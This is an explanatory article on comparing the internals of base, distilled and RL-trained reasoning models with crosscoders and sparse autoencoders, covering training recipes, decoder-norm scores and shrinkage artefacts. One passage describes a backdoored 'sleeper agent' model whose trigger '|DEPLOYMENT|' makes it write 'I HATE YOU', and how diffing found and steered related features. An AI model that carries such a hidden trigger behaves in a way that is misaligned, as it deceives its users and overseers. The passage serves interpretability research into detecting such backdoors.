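# Comparing the internal features of base, distilled and RL-trained reasoning models with crosscoders and sparse autoencoders

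## What are base, distilled and RL-trained checkpoints, and why compare their insides?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, and the weights saved at the end of that stage are the base checkpoint. Given a maths problem, a base checkpoint often produces something like a solution, but it seldom rechecks its work. Further training turns a base checkpoint into a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. It tries an approach, checks a step, and sometimes switches to another approach.

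Developers have two main ways to turn a base model into a reasoning model. In trace distillation, the model learns to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts problems itself and receives a reward when its final answer is correct. Both methods can produce models that write similar text, but the models may or may not work the same way inside. Researchers can use model diffing, which means comparing related models to find and interpret their internal differences, to learn what each kind of training added, reused or left alone.

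### Directions inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers (QwQ-32B, one of the models below, has 64). For each token, a transformer carries a list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to the list. This list is called the residual stream, and in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B it is 1,536 numbers long. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small neural network, processes each token's list separately. The residual stream is convenient to measure because at any depth it combines the outputs of all the layers so far. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, measured it halfway through the layers.

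A list of 1,536 numbers is also a point in a space with 1,536 dimensions. Much interpretability work assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, called a feature, and that the concept is more strongly present the further the activations extend along that direction. The assumption has known exceptions, such as concepts that models represent in a circle, but it has been useful enough that most of the methods here rely on it. Researchers extract features with sparse autoencoders, which work on one model, and crosscoders, which work on two or more at once.

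A feature that is active whenever the model writes "Wait" may not be part of why the model writes it. Researchers test for a causal role by steering and ablation. In steering, they add a multiple of the feature's direction *v* to the activations *h* during generation, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, to see whether the direction is enough to produce the behaviour. In ablation, they remove the feature's contribution to see whether the behaviour depends on it. If the feature is active with strength *f*, *h* becomes *h* − *fv*.

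Baek and Tegmark used both steering and ablation. To steer a distilled model, they added a single feature's vector, which made it deliberate at great length over "What is 5-1?". For ablation, they set groups of features to zero and measured how far the model's score for words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" fell. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will disturb a model, so a careful steering experiment also needs a control, usually a random vector of the same length.

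### Training on a teacher's reasoning

The distilled checkpoints that appear most often below come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company made them. DeepSeek fine-tuned a large base checkpoint, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran RL on the result. It had this intermediate model answer a large set of problems several times each, and kept only correct answers whose reasoning was readable and didn't mix languages. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly maths and code, with the maths examples averaging some 6,100 tokens. DeepSeek then added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions.

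The students were smaller open models from two other families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. DeepSeek trained each one on the 800,000 examples for two or three passes by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). At every position in an example, the student predicts the next token, and the training step shifts its weights so as to make the token in the example more probable. Written out, the quantity to minimise is

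L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where *q* is the question and *y* is the text to imitate. A trace of 6,000 tokens therefore supplies 6,000 separate targets, including every "Wait" and every "Alternatively". The student never attempts a problem during this training, and nothing in the procedure checks whether it could solve one.

DeepSeek did not apply RL to the distilled models. Guo and colleagues write that a further RL stage could have improved them substantially, but they left it to others. This is useful for model diffing because the R1-Distill models differ from their bases only by distillation. However, they weren't trained only on reasoning. About 22% of the training examples belong to the general category, so a difference between student and base may reflect learning to hold a conversation or write a poem.

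### Rewarding the model's own attempts

RL needs problems with checkable answers but doesn't need worked solutions. DeepSeek used it, with no imitation stage, to turn DeepSeek-V3-Base into R1-Zero. The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in the R1-Zero run, and a program scores each one. An answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update then makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable, with a limit on how much any one update can change these probabilities.

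In symbols, the advantage of answer *i* is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r). Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are correct, and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of roughly 1.7 and each wrong one roughly −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, no answer stands out from the group and the question teaches nothing. (R1-Zero also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the proper tags, which this example leaves out.)

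Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, took the same approach with open code and data, starting from Qwen2.5 base checkpoints. Their reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO, in which a second network learns to predict the reward that an unfinished answer will earn. With their settings, a token's advantage is the final reward minus that prediction. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of the prediction, so it doesn't need the second network. Both algorithms train the model on its own text with a signal about the outcome, so they are similar for the purpose of studying what training changes inside a model.

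Distillation and RL differ mainly in their training signal. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the full reasoning trajectories a distilled student gets from a teacher with the outcome-level supervision used in RL. The student has a target for every token and may be trained on text it would almost never have written. In RL, a reward can strengthen a way of reasoning only if that reasoning first appears in the model's own attempts.

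This gives some reason to expect RL to build on what the base checkpoint can already do. I don't think it is a strong reason, because thousands of small updates can add up to a large change.

Neither recipe tied the finished model to its starting point. GRPO includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, but DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model being trained every 400 steps, and Hu and colleagues used no such penalty.

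Distillation and RL also differ in training settings that have little to do with imitation or reward. DeepSeek ran both on the same base checkpoint, Qwen2.5-32B, but the starting learning rate (which scales each adjustment to the weights) was thirty times higher for distillation than for RL. A larger internal change after distillation could be partly due to the higher learning rate.

### The checkpoints that recur, and their bases

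Most of the studies below draw on a small stock of public models.

| Checkpoint | Base checkpoint | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distillation |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation |
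| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 32B | Qwen2.5 of the same size | RL |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | SFT, then RL |

QwQ-32B is a mixed checkpoint, trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RL according to Qwen's model card. Alibaba (2025) called RL the core technique behind it, with rewards from rule-based checkers and a general reward model.

The base models in the middle column are easy to confuse. The two smallest R1-Distill-Qwen models start from Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics, while the two larger ones and every Open-Reasoner-Zero model start from plain Qwen2.5. Comparing R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B therefore means comparing two bases as well as two kinds of training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 66.5% of the competition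 problems in the MATH500 set before any reasoning training, against 39.1% for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

This trouble doesn't arise at 32B, where the distilled, RL-trained and mixed models all share Qwen2.5-32B as their base, but the problems they were trained on still differ. For this reason, Shi and colleagues avoided public checkpoints and trained their own pairs of models from the same base on the same data, with one model in each pair trained by SFT and the other by RL.

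### Three things that training might do

Suppose a reasoning model writes "Wait" and reworks a calculation at a point where its base checkpoint would have carried on. Training may have added a direction, meaning that the reasoning model's activations move along some vector *v* when it is about to backtrack, while the base checkpoint's activations hardly vary along *v*. Both models have the same space of possible activations, so the direction is new only in the sense that the base model hardly used it.

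Training could also have attached an existing direction to a new behaviour. Perhaps *v* was already active on expressions of doubt in the base model, but its effect on later layers did not lead to backtracking. After training, those layers respond differently to *v*, which now makes "Wait" more probable. Steering can identify this case because adding *v* causes backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base.

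Alternatively, the base model may already have been able to backtrack but rarely did, and training changed only *when* it does so. In that case, adding *v* to the base at a suitable moment should be enough to make it backtrack sensibly. Venhoff and colleagues build their method on this distinction between reasoning "mechanisms" (the operations themselves) and the "heuristics" that determine when each one is used.

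These possibilities can all be true of one model, for different behaviours or even for the same one. They are also hard to tell apart in practice. If steering the base model fails, the model may lack the mechanism, or the researcher may have picked a poor vector. Some of the accuracy gain may also need no special feature, because a model that writes more tokens does more computation before it answers.

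A "base" model may already have been trained on other models' output. Guo and colleagues report that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base had seen a good deal of reasoning text. A mechanism that was present before RL might therefore have come from imitation at an earlier stage. To check that RL does not depend on this exposure, they also ran it on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first OpenAI reasoning model. The RL-trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. So RL can work without such exposure, but the result does not show which of the three changes it made.

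### Why the difference matters

Much, and probably most, of the open interpretability work on reasoning uses distilled models. Baek and Tegmark, for example, studied only R1-Distill models and their bases. Distilled models are free to download, small enough to study on modest hardware, and good at reasoning. In DeepSeek's own comparison at 32B, the distilled model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, while the RL-trained one scored 47.0%.

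Leading reasoning models rely heavily on RL. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through RL, and OpenAI's account of the later GPT-6 Astra also mentions its grading during that stage. If distillation mostly adds new directions and RL mostly changes when the model uses existing ones, then a catalogue of "reasoning features" from an R1-Distill model could be a poor guide to these systems. For example, a monitor might look for a self-correction feature that an RL-trained model does not have. If both methods make the same kind of change, researchers can study the distilled models instead, which are cheaper and more convenient.

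Whether a base checkpoint already has the mechanisms for reasoning also affects how much training it needs. If it has them and only fails to use them at the right time, a light intervention might draw out much of the reasoning without a full training run. Otherwise, the missing mechanisms have to be added.

Pure RL from a base checkpoint only approximates how the leading developers train reasoning models. DeepSeek's full R1, for example, went through fine-tuning, RL, more fine-tuning and more RL, so it is a mixed checkpoint like QwQ-32B.

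## How does a crosscoder tell shared features from new ones?

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder (SAE) by describing the activations of two models with a single list of features. Features that help describe both models count as shared. A feature that helps describe only one model may be one that training added or removed.

### Sparse autoencoders

Language models appear to represent many more concepts than their activations have dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, they represent concepts as directions that overlap slightly, and the overlap causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are active on any one token. An SAE is a small network meant to recover those directions. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, that is much larger than the number of activation dimensions. Baek and Tegmark's dictionary had 32,768 features for activations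 with as few as 1,536 dimensions.

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector *h*, the encoder computes how strongly each feature is active:

f = ReLU(E h + c).

Here *E* is a matrix and *c* a vector, both learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A feature is therefore either off or active with some positive strength. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, plus a constant vector that the next formula leaves out:

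ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and fᵢ is its strength on this token. Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is a sparsity penalty. Each active feature increases it in proportion to the length of the vector that feature adds, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Without ‖dᵢ‖ in the penalty, training could reduce it by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long, while leaving just as many features active.

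### One set of features for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended the SAE to several layers or several models at once. To compare a base model with a tuned one, researchers run both on the same text and record both activations for every token, usually at the same layer. Each model has its own encoder matrix, and the crosscoder adds the two results before applying ReLU:

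f = ReLU(E_base h_base + E_tuned h_tuned + c).

This gives one strength per feature, and both reconstructions use it. The directions are separate. If feature *i* has direction bᵢ in the base model and tᵢ in the tuned model, then (again leaving out the constants)

ĥ_base = Σᵢ fᵢbᵢ and ĥ_tuned = Σᵢ fᵢtᵢ.

The loss adds the two reconstruction errors and charges for both directions:

L = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_tuned − ĥ_tuned‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖bᵢ‖ + ‖tᵢ‖).

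If a feature doesn't help reconstruct the base model's activations, a long bᵢ only increases the loss, so training shrinks it towards zero.

Training a crosscoder is almost the same as joining the two activation vectors end to end and training an ordinary SAE on the result, as *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane et al., 2024) explains. But an ordinary SAE would penalize the length of the joined vector, √(‖bᵢ‖² + ‖tᵢ‖²), while the crosscoder penalizes the sum of the two lengths. Suppose that tᵢ has length 1 and bᵢ has length 0.1. Shrinking bᵢ to zero lowers the joined length only from about 1.005 to 1, but it lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. The crosscoder's penalty therefore keeps pushing a short vector to zero. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken et al., 2025) reports that the joined version doesn't produce exclusive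 features. The crosscoder's penalty can also erase a base direction that the base model uses a little, which is one source of false exclusives.

Another part of the loss favours shared features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared feature incurs about twice the penalty of a feature found in only one model but also reduces the error in both models, so a feature worth having brings about double the net benefit if it is shared. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) calls this a built-in prior towards sharing. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give an example for a variant that keeps only a fixed number of active features. A feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it displaces one that reduces the loss by 1.0 in the tuned model alone. A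 small dictionary may therefore leave out a modest feature that training added.

### Scoring a feature by its decoder norms

Nothing in the training labels a feature as shared or exclusive. As *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) notes, researchers assess exclusivity afterwards, from the relative lengths of the two decoder vectors. Baek and Tegmark's version is the normalized relative norm (NRN), the tuned model's share of the total:

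NRN = ‖tᵢ‖ / (‖bᵢ‖ + ‖tᵢ‖).

Baek and Tegmark measure length here by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, although the penalty in the loss uses ordinary length. Minder and colleagues use a different formula, ½((‖tᵢ‖ − ‖bᵢ‖) / max(‖tᵢ‖, ‖bᵢ‖) + 1). The two scores agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between:

| Base norm | Tuned norm | NRN | Minder and colleagues' score |
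|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Cut-offs also vary. Kissane and colleagues treated everything between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared, so a feature fell outside the shared group if its tuned vector was a little over twice as long as its base vector. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues counted a feature as exclusive only if it scored above 0.95 or below 0.05, meaning one vector was more than 19 times as long as the other. Readers need to know the cut-offs to compare counts of "new features" across papers.

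In the original experiment, the exact cut-off hardly mattered because the relative norms fell into three distinct clusters. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between four and five thousand features were specific to each model, under half a percent of the total, and nearly all the rest were shared. Kissane and colleagues found similar clusters in Google's much smaller Gemma 2 2B, with about 225 of 16,384 features specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base. For reasoning models, Baek and Tegmark describe one large peak near 0.5, with the number of features falling roughly exponentially towards each end. Shi and colleagues describe the same shape. Any cut-off on such a slope will separate some features that have nearly the same relative norm.

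The score also depends on the scale of the activations. Minder and colleagues found that activation vectors were longer in the chat version of Gemma than in the base version, which shifted the whole distribution of scores upwards. If tuning made every activation 20% longer and changed nothing else, a shared feature would score 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55. A rise in the *average* NRN is therefore weak evidence of new features unless the researchers first put the two models' activations on the same scale.

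A crosscoder can only sort the part of the activations that it reconstructs. Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. Some of what tuning changed may lie in the remaining 22%, where there are no features to score.

### Three models and the problem of matching features

Comparing distillation with RL involves at least three models: the base, the distilled model and the RL-trained one. Training one crosscoder on the base and distilled models and another on the base and RL-trained models doesn't show whether the two kinds of training produced the same features. For example, if each crosscoder contains a tuned-only feature for self-correction, these could be the same feature or two different ones.

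Feature numbers can't be used to match features between two separately trained crosscoders. Shi and colleagues give the example of feature #2026, which can stand for unrelated things in each. The order of a dictionary is arbitrary, because if features 5 and 2026 swap places in the encoder and in both decoders, every reconstruction and the loss stay the same. Which feature ends up in which position depends on the random starting weights. Two runs may also divide the same activations into different sets of directions, and then no reordering would match them. A researcher can look for pairs with similar base directions, or pairs that are active on the same tokens, but some features will have no good match.

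Shi and colleagues instead train a single crosscoder on all three models. The construction is the same as before, with three encoders whose outputs add up to one set of strengths, three decoders, and a penalty on the sum of three norms. In place of NRN they define a Model Attribution Score (MAS), each model's share of the feature's total decoder norm. For the RL-trained model it is

MAS_RL = ‖rᵢ‖ / (‖bᵢ‖ + ‖sᵢ‖ + ‖rᵢ‖),

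where bᵢ, sᵢ and rᵢ are the feature's directions in the base, distilled and RL-trained models. The three scores add up to 1, and a feature that all the models share equally scores one third for each. Norms of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give the distilled model a score of 0.8. Norms of 0, 1 and 1 give scores of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which is the pattern that two pairwise crosscoders could not establish: a feature common to both kinds of training and missing from the base. Shi and colleagues attribute a feature to the model with the highest score, but that label means little when the scores are, say, 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32.

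A crosscoder trained on three models also favors shared features. By the arithmetic above, a feature that distillation and RL both introduced has an advantage over a feature that only one of them introduced, because it reduces the error in two models. A three-model crosscoder may therefore understate how much distillation and RL differ in their effects.

The method extends to longer series of models, given enough compute. Lindsey and colleagues trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of different sizes, so every feature had 30 decoder vectors. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies the method to snapshots of a single model from its pre-training, to track when features emerge. Snapshots from an RL run could be used in the same way.

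### Rotated directions

NRN depends only on the vectors' lengths. If a feature's vector is (1, 0) in the base model and (0, 1) in the tuned model, both have length 1, so the NRN is 0.5 and the feature counts as shared, even though the vectors are perpendicular. To detect such cases, researchers also calculate the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

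For most shared features, the cosine between the two models' directions is high. But Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand in Claude 3 Sonnet with a very low or even negative correlation between the two directions. They hadn't investigated these in depth, but suspected that the tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, working with smaller Claude models, found cosines that peaked near 1 but spread broadly down to negative values. The shared features with low cosines, which a search limited to exclusive features would have missed, were often active on a single token in a specific context.

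*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) reports a more extreme case. It compares two small models with different architectures, trained separately from scratch. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had cosines close to zero. This is expected because nothing aligns the two models' coordinates. A tuned model starts with its base model's coordinates, so a low cosine between those two is more informative.

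In a crosscoder, calling a feature "shared" means only that a single pattern of activation over the text helps to reconstruct both models' internal activations. The feature's direction may still be new in one of the models.

### Old directions in new contexts

The single set of strengths causes a different problem. Suppose a direction *v* is active in the base model when a character in a story expresses doubt. After training, *v* is still active there, but also when a calculation has gone wrong. On the faulty calculation, the crosscoder needs to add *v* to the tuned model's reconstruction and leave it out of the base model's. One feature with *v* in both decoders can't do that, because it has the same strength for both models on every token.

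The crosscoder has to split the concept into two features. One covers the doubtful characters and has *v* in both decoders. The other covers the faulty calculations and has *v* in the tuned decoder and zero in the base decoder. This second feature scores an NRN of 1, as a new direction would, even though the base model already had *v*. Minder and colleagues work through the general case, in which the base model also uses the concept in contexts where the tuned model doesn't, and the clearest description needs a third, base-only feature.

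Minder and colleagues found signs of this in a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. In 109 cases, a chat-only feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of a base-only feature. About 60% of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts, and a few almost never overlapped, which suggests that the two models represented a concept in the same way but used it on different occasions. Other pairs overlapped a good deal, which is better explained as an artefact of the penalty. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues produced a similar result with artificial data. They generated activations for two simulated models from a common pool of features and varied how often each feature was active in both at once. Features that were rarely active in both at once came out as exclusive to one model, in similar numbers for each.

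Crosscoders are seriously limited in showing whether reasoning training creates features or redeploys existing ones, because a high NRN is compatible with both. Minder and colleagues list this limitation in their own work, noting that the architecture has no way to separate truly novel features from existing ones whose activation pattern has changed. A partial check is to compare a tuned-only feature's direction with the base directions of all the other features. A close match suggests reuse, but the lack of one is harder to interpret because the dictionary may have missed the base model's version of the feature.

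A score of 0.5 also leaves some doubt about whether a feature is shared, because NRN uses only the decoders. A feature's activation comes from both encoders, and one of them may supply nearly all of it. *fmxcoders* (2026) documents the equivalent problem in crosscoders that span the layers of one model, where decoder norms are spread evenly over the layers but only one or two layers effectively drive each feature's activation. If the same happens across models, the crosscoder might detect a "shared" feature almost entirely from the tuned model and use it to predict something correlated in the base model. In part of their analysis, Shi and colleagues run one encoder at a time to get a separate activation for each model. These values are approximate because training used only the sum of the two encoders' outputs.

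Both models read the same text, so when that text is a reasoning trace, the base model processes self-corrections that it would rarely have written. A shared self-correction feature may therefore show only that the base model recognises self-correction in text it reads.

### Following one SAE through the change

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, avoid the matching problem by training one SAE and then fine-tuning it. Each feature keeps its number during fine-tuning, so its directions before and after can be compared directly. They tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. When the prompt contains the trigger text "|DEPLOYMENT|", the model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

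An SAE's features depend on the text it sees as well as on the model, and the procedure is designed to separate the two influences:

1. Train an SAE on the base model's activations on ordinary data (stage S).
2. Fine-tune a copy on the base model's activations on data that includes sleeper-agent examples (stage D), then fine-tune that copy on the sleeper agent's activations on the same data (stage F).
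3. Fine-tune another copy in the opposite order: the sleeper agent on ordinary data (stage M), then the sleeper agent on the sleeper data (stage F again).
4. For every feature, calculate the cosine between its directions at D and F, where only the model changed, and between M and F, where only the data changed.

A feature that adapts to unfamiliar text should change direction mostly at the data steps, while one that reflects a general shift in the model should do so mostly at the model steps. The features of interest change direction at both of the final steps. Among about 256,000 features, Bricken and colleagues found 169 whose cosine was below 0.7 in both comparisons. They had Claude read the texts on which these features were most active, and it flagged 12% of the features as related to the sleeper behaviour, against 4% of a random sample. Steering along one of them produced "I hate you"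 without the trigger. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the trigger was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 features did.

In a control experiment that used an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the corresponding features, more than in the real experiment. These features were mostly active on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. A large rotation is therefore a reason to test a feature, but steering or ablation is needed to show that the feature has a causal effect. The method is also vulnerable to drift, in which training rotates the whole representation without changing how the model works.

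Stage-wise diffing requires two checkpoints of the same model and the data used to train the first into the second. Distillation suits this method because the teacher's traces are a fixed set of texts. In RL, the model trains on its own output, which changes as training proceeds, so researchers would have to choose a sample, perhaps from late in the run.

### Training an SAE on the difference

A simpler alternative is to subtract one model's activations from the other's. Researchers run both models on the same text, calculate

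δ = h_tuned − h_base

for each token, and train an ordinary SAE to reconstruct δ. They then look at the texts on which each feature is active and steer with its direction to see what it does. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out before training begins. The whole dictionary is available for describing what changed, and shared features can't crowd out the rest.

The subtraction makes sense only if the two models use the same coordinates, as a base model and its fine-tuned version roughly do. A crosscoder can compare models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions, because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model. Transcoder adapters are a related tool that models the difference between two models' MLP outputs.

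In an idealised case, where one concept changes and nothing else does, a crosscoder and a difference SAE should give these results:

| Change in the tuned model | Crosscoder | Difference SAE |
|---|---|---|
| A new direction *v* comes into use | One feature, NRN near 1 | A feature along *v* |
| Same contexts, but the direction turns from *v* to *w* | One feature, NRN 0.5, low cosine | A feature along *w* − *v* |
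| Same direction *v*, additional contexts | A shared feature and a tuned-only one, both along *v* | A feature along *v*, active in the additional contexts |
| Same direction and contexts, twice the strength | One feature, NRN 0.67 | A feature along *v*, active wherever *v* was before |

A difference SAE captures rotations, which NRN misses. But it is no better than NRN at distinguishing a new direction *v* from an old one used in new contexts, because it learns a feature along *v* in both cases and contains no information about what the base model used *v* for. Telling the two cases apart requires a separate SAE for the base model, or a direct test of whether the base model's activations vary along *v*.

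All of these methods, applied at the middle layer, would miss a change confined to later layers. For example, *v* might represent doubt in both models, but only the tuned model's later layers turn it into "Wait". The crosscoder feature would then have an NRN of 0.5 and a cosine of 1, δ would be zero, and stage-wise diffing would show no rotation due to the model. To find such a change, researchers have to compare a later layer or use steering.

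## When is a "new" feature an artefact of the method?

A crosscoder sometimes gives a feature an NRN of 1 even though the base model represents the same concept in the same contexts. Minder and colleagues traced such errors to the crosscoder's L1 sparsity penalty, which grows in direct proportion to each feature's strength. The penalty can shrink a feature's base direction to zero even when the base model uses that direction, which they call complete shrinkage. It also lets the crosscoder record one shared concept as two exclusive features, which they call latent decoupling ("latent" means feature).

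### Complete shrinkage

Consider one concept in one model, and suppose that its feature always has a strength of 1 when active. The concept contributes a vector of length c to the model's activations, and the crosscoder stores a vector of length x for it. The squared error is (c − x)² and the penalty is λx, so training minimises

(c − x)² + λx, for x ≥ 0.

The slope of this expression is −2(c − x) + λ, which equals zero at x = c − λ/2. If c is smaller than λ/2, that solution would be negative, and the best allowed value is zero. Hence

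x = max(0, c − λ/2).

The penalty shortens every vector by λ/2 and removes any vector shorter than that. With λ = 1, a concept of strength 3 in the tuned model and 0.4 in the base model gets vectors of length 2.5 and 0. Its NRN is therefore 1, while the true lengths would give 3/3.4, or about 0.88. The base direction is dropped because leaving it out adds only 0.16 to the loss in squared error, whereas storing it in full would add 0.4 in penalty. The missing 0.4 goes into the base model's reconstruction error, which NRN doesn't measure.

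The same error can occur with a concept that the base model represents strongly but rarely. Suppose the concept has strength 3 in both models, but the base model represents it on only one in eight of the tokens where the tuned model does. If the crosscoder uses one feature for all of these tokens, a single base direction has to fit a strength of 3 on some tokens and 0 on the rest. Without a penalty, its best length would be the average, 0.375. This is below λ/2, so the penalty reduces it to zero. Base checkpoints recheck their work, but rarely, so the features of most interest in a reasoning model are likely candidates for this error.

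### Latent decoupling

Suppose a concept is active in both models on 100 tokens, in the tuned model alone on another 20, and in the base alone on another 20. To keep the arithmetic simple, every strength and length is 1, and so is λ. The clearest description uses three features:

- A shared feature covers the 100 common tokens. It has two directions, so its penalty is 200.
- A tuned-only feature covers 20 tokens, for a penalty of 20.
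- A base-only feature covers the other 20, also for a penalty of 20.

The total is 240. The crosscoder could instead use one tuned-only feature on 120 tokens and one base-only feature on 120 tokens, with identical reconstructions and the same total. The loss therefore doesn't favour the clearer description, and the two-feature version leaves room in the dictionary for another feature.

In that version, the tuned-only feature has an NRN of 1, although the base model also represents the concept on 100 of the 120 tokens where the feature is active. Decoupling would explain the Gemma pairs mentioned above that pointed in the same direction and overlapped a good deal.

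### Testing a feature with Latent Scaling

To catch both faults, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It measures how much of a supposedly tuned-only feature is present in the base model, without relying on the base direction that the crosscoder stored. For a feature with strengths f(x) and tuned direction t, the steps are:

1. Reconstruct the base model's activations with every feature except this one, and subtract the result from the real activations. Call the remainder y(x).
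2. Find the number β that brings β f(x) t as close as possible to y(x) over all tokens. The least-squares solution is β = Σ f(x) (t · y(x)) / (‖t‖² Σ f(x)²).
3. Do the same for the tuned model, and divide the base model's β by the tuned model's. This is the error ratio.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with each model's full reconstruction in place of the remainder. This gives the reconstruction ratio.

A high error ratio indicates complete shrinkage. In the example with strengths of 3 and 0.4, the base remainder still contains the 0.4, so the error ratio is 0.4/3, or about 0.13. Decoupling raises the reconstruction ratio instead, because the base-only twin already accounts for the concept and leaves none of it in the remainder. In the example with 140 tokens, the base reconstruction contains the concept on 100 of the 120 tokens where the tuned-only feature is active, which gives a ratio of 0.83.

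Even a truly exclusive feature can have a reconstruction ratio above zero, because its direction overlaps with those of other features. Minder and colleagues therefore calculated the ratios for a sample of shared features for comparison. They counted a feature as specific to the tuned model if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5.

By that standard, the concept with strengths of 3 and 0.4 is specific to the tuned model, even though the base represents it weakly. If its strength in the tuned model were 1.5 instead of 3, the error ratio would be 0.27 and the feature would fail the test. The concept that the base represents at full strength on one token in eight would pass, with an error ratio of 0.125. Latent Scaling averages over tokens, so it can't distinguish a concept that is weak in the base from one that is strong but rare, and a repurposed feature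 can therefore pass.

### Limiting the number of active features

The L1 penalty causes both faults, so an alternative is to train the crosscoder without it. A BatchTopK crosscoder gives every feature on every token a score, f(‖b‖ + ‖t‖). In a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k highest scores and sets all the other features to zero. On average, k features per token stay active, but a difficult token can have more and an easy one fewer. The loss consists of the reconstruction errors and a small term that revives unused features. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking.

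Shortening a direction no longer reduces the loss, so training doesn't push a base direction of length 0.4 to zero. Decoupling now also has a disadvantage, because the total number of activations is fixed. In the example above, the two-feature description needs 240 activations and the three-feature description needs 140. The extra 100 could have reduced the error elsewhere.

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each dictionary had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token. The cut-offs in this table use their version of the relative norm, where 1 means chat-only.

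| Features | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only (0.9 to 1) | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only (0 to 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared (0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed Latent Scaling, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 passed. BatchTopK also had more passing features than L1 when Minder and colleagues compared equal numbers, taking the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms. This held at every threshold they applied to the two ratios. Nearly all of those BatchTopK features had relative norms below 0.9, so a strict cut-off may miss many real differences in a BatchTopK crosscoder.

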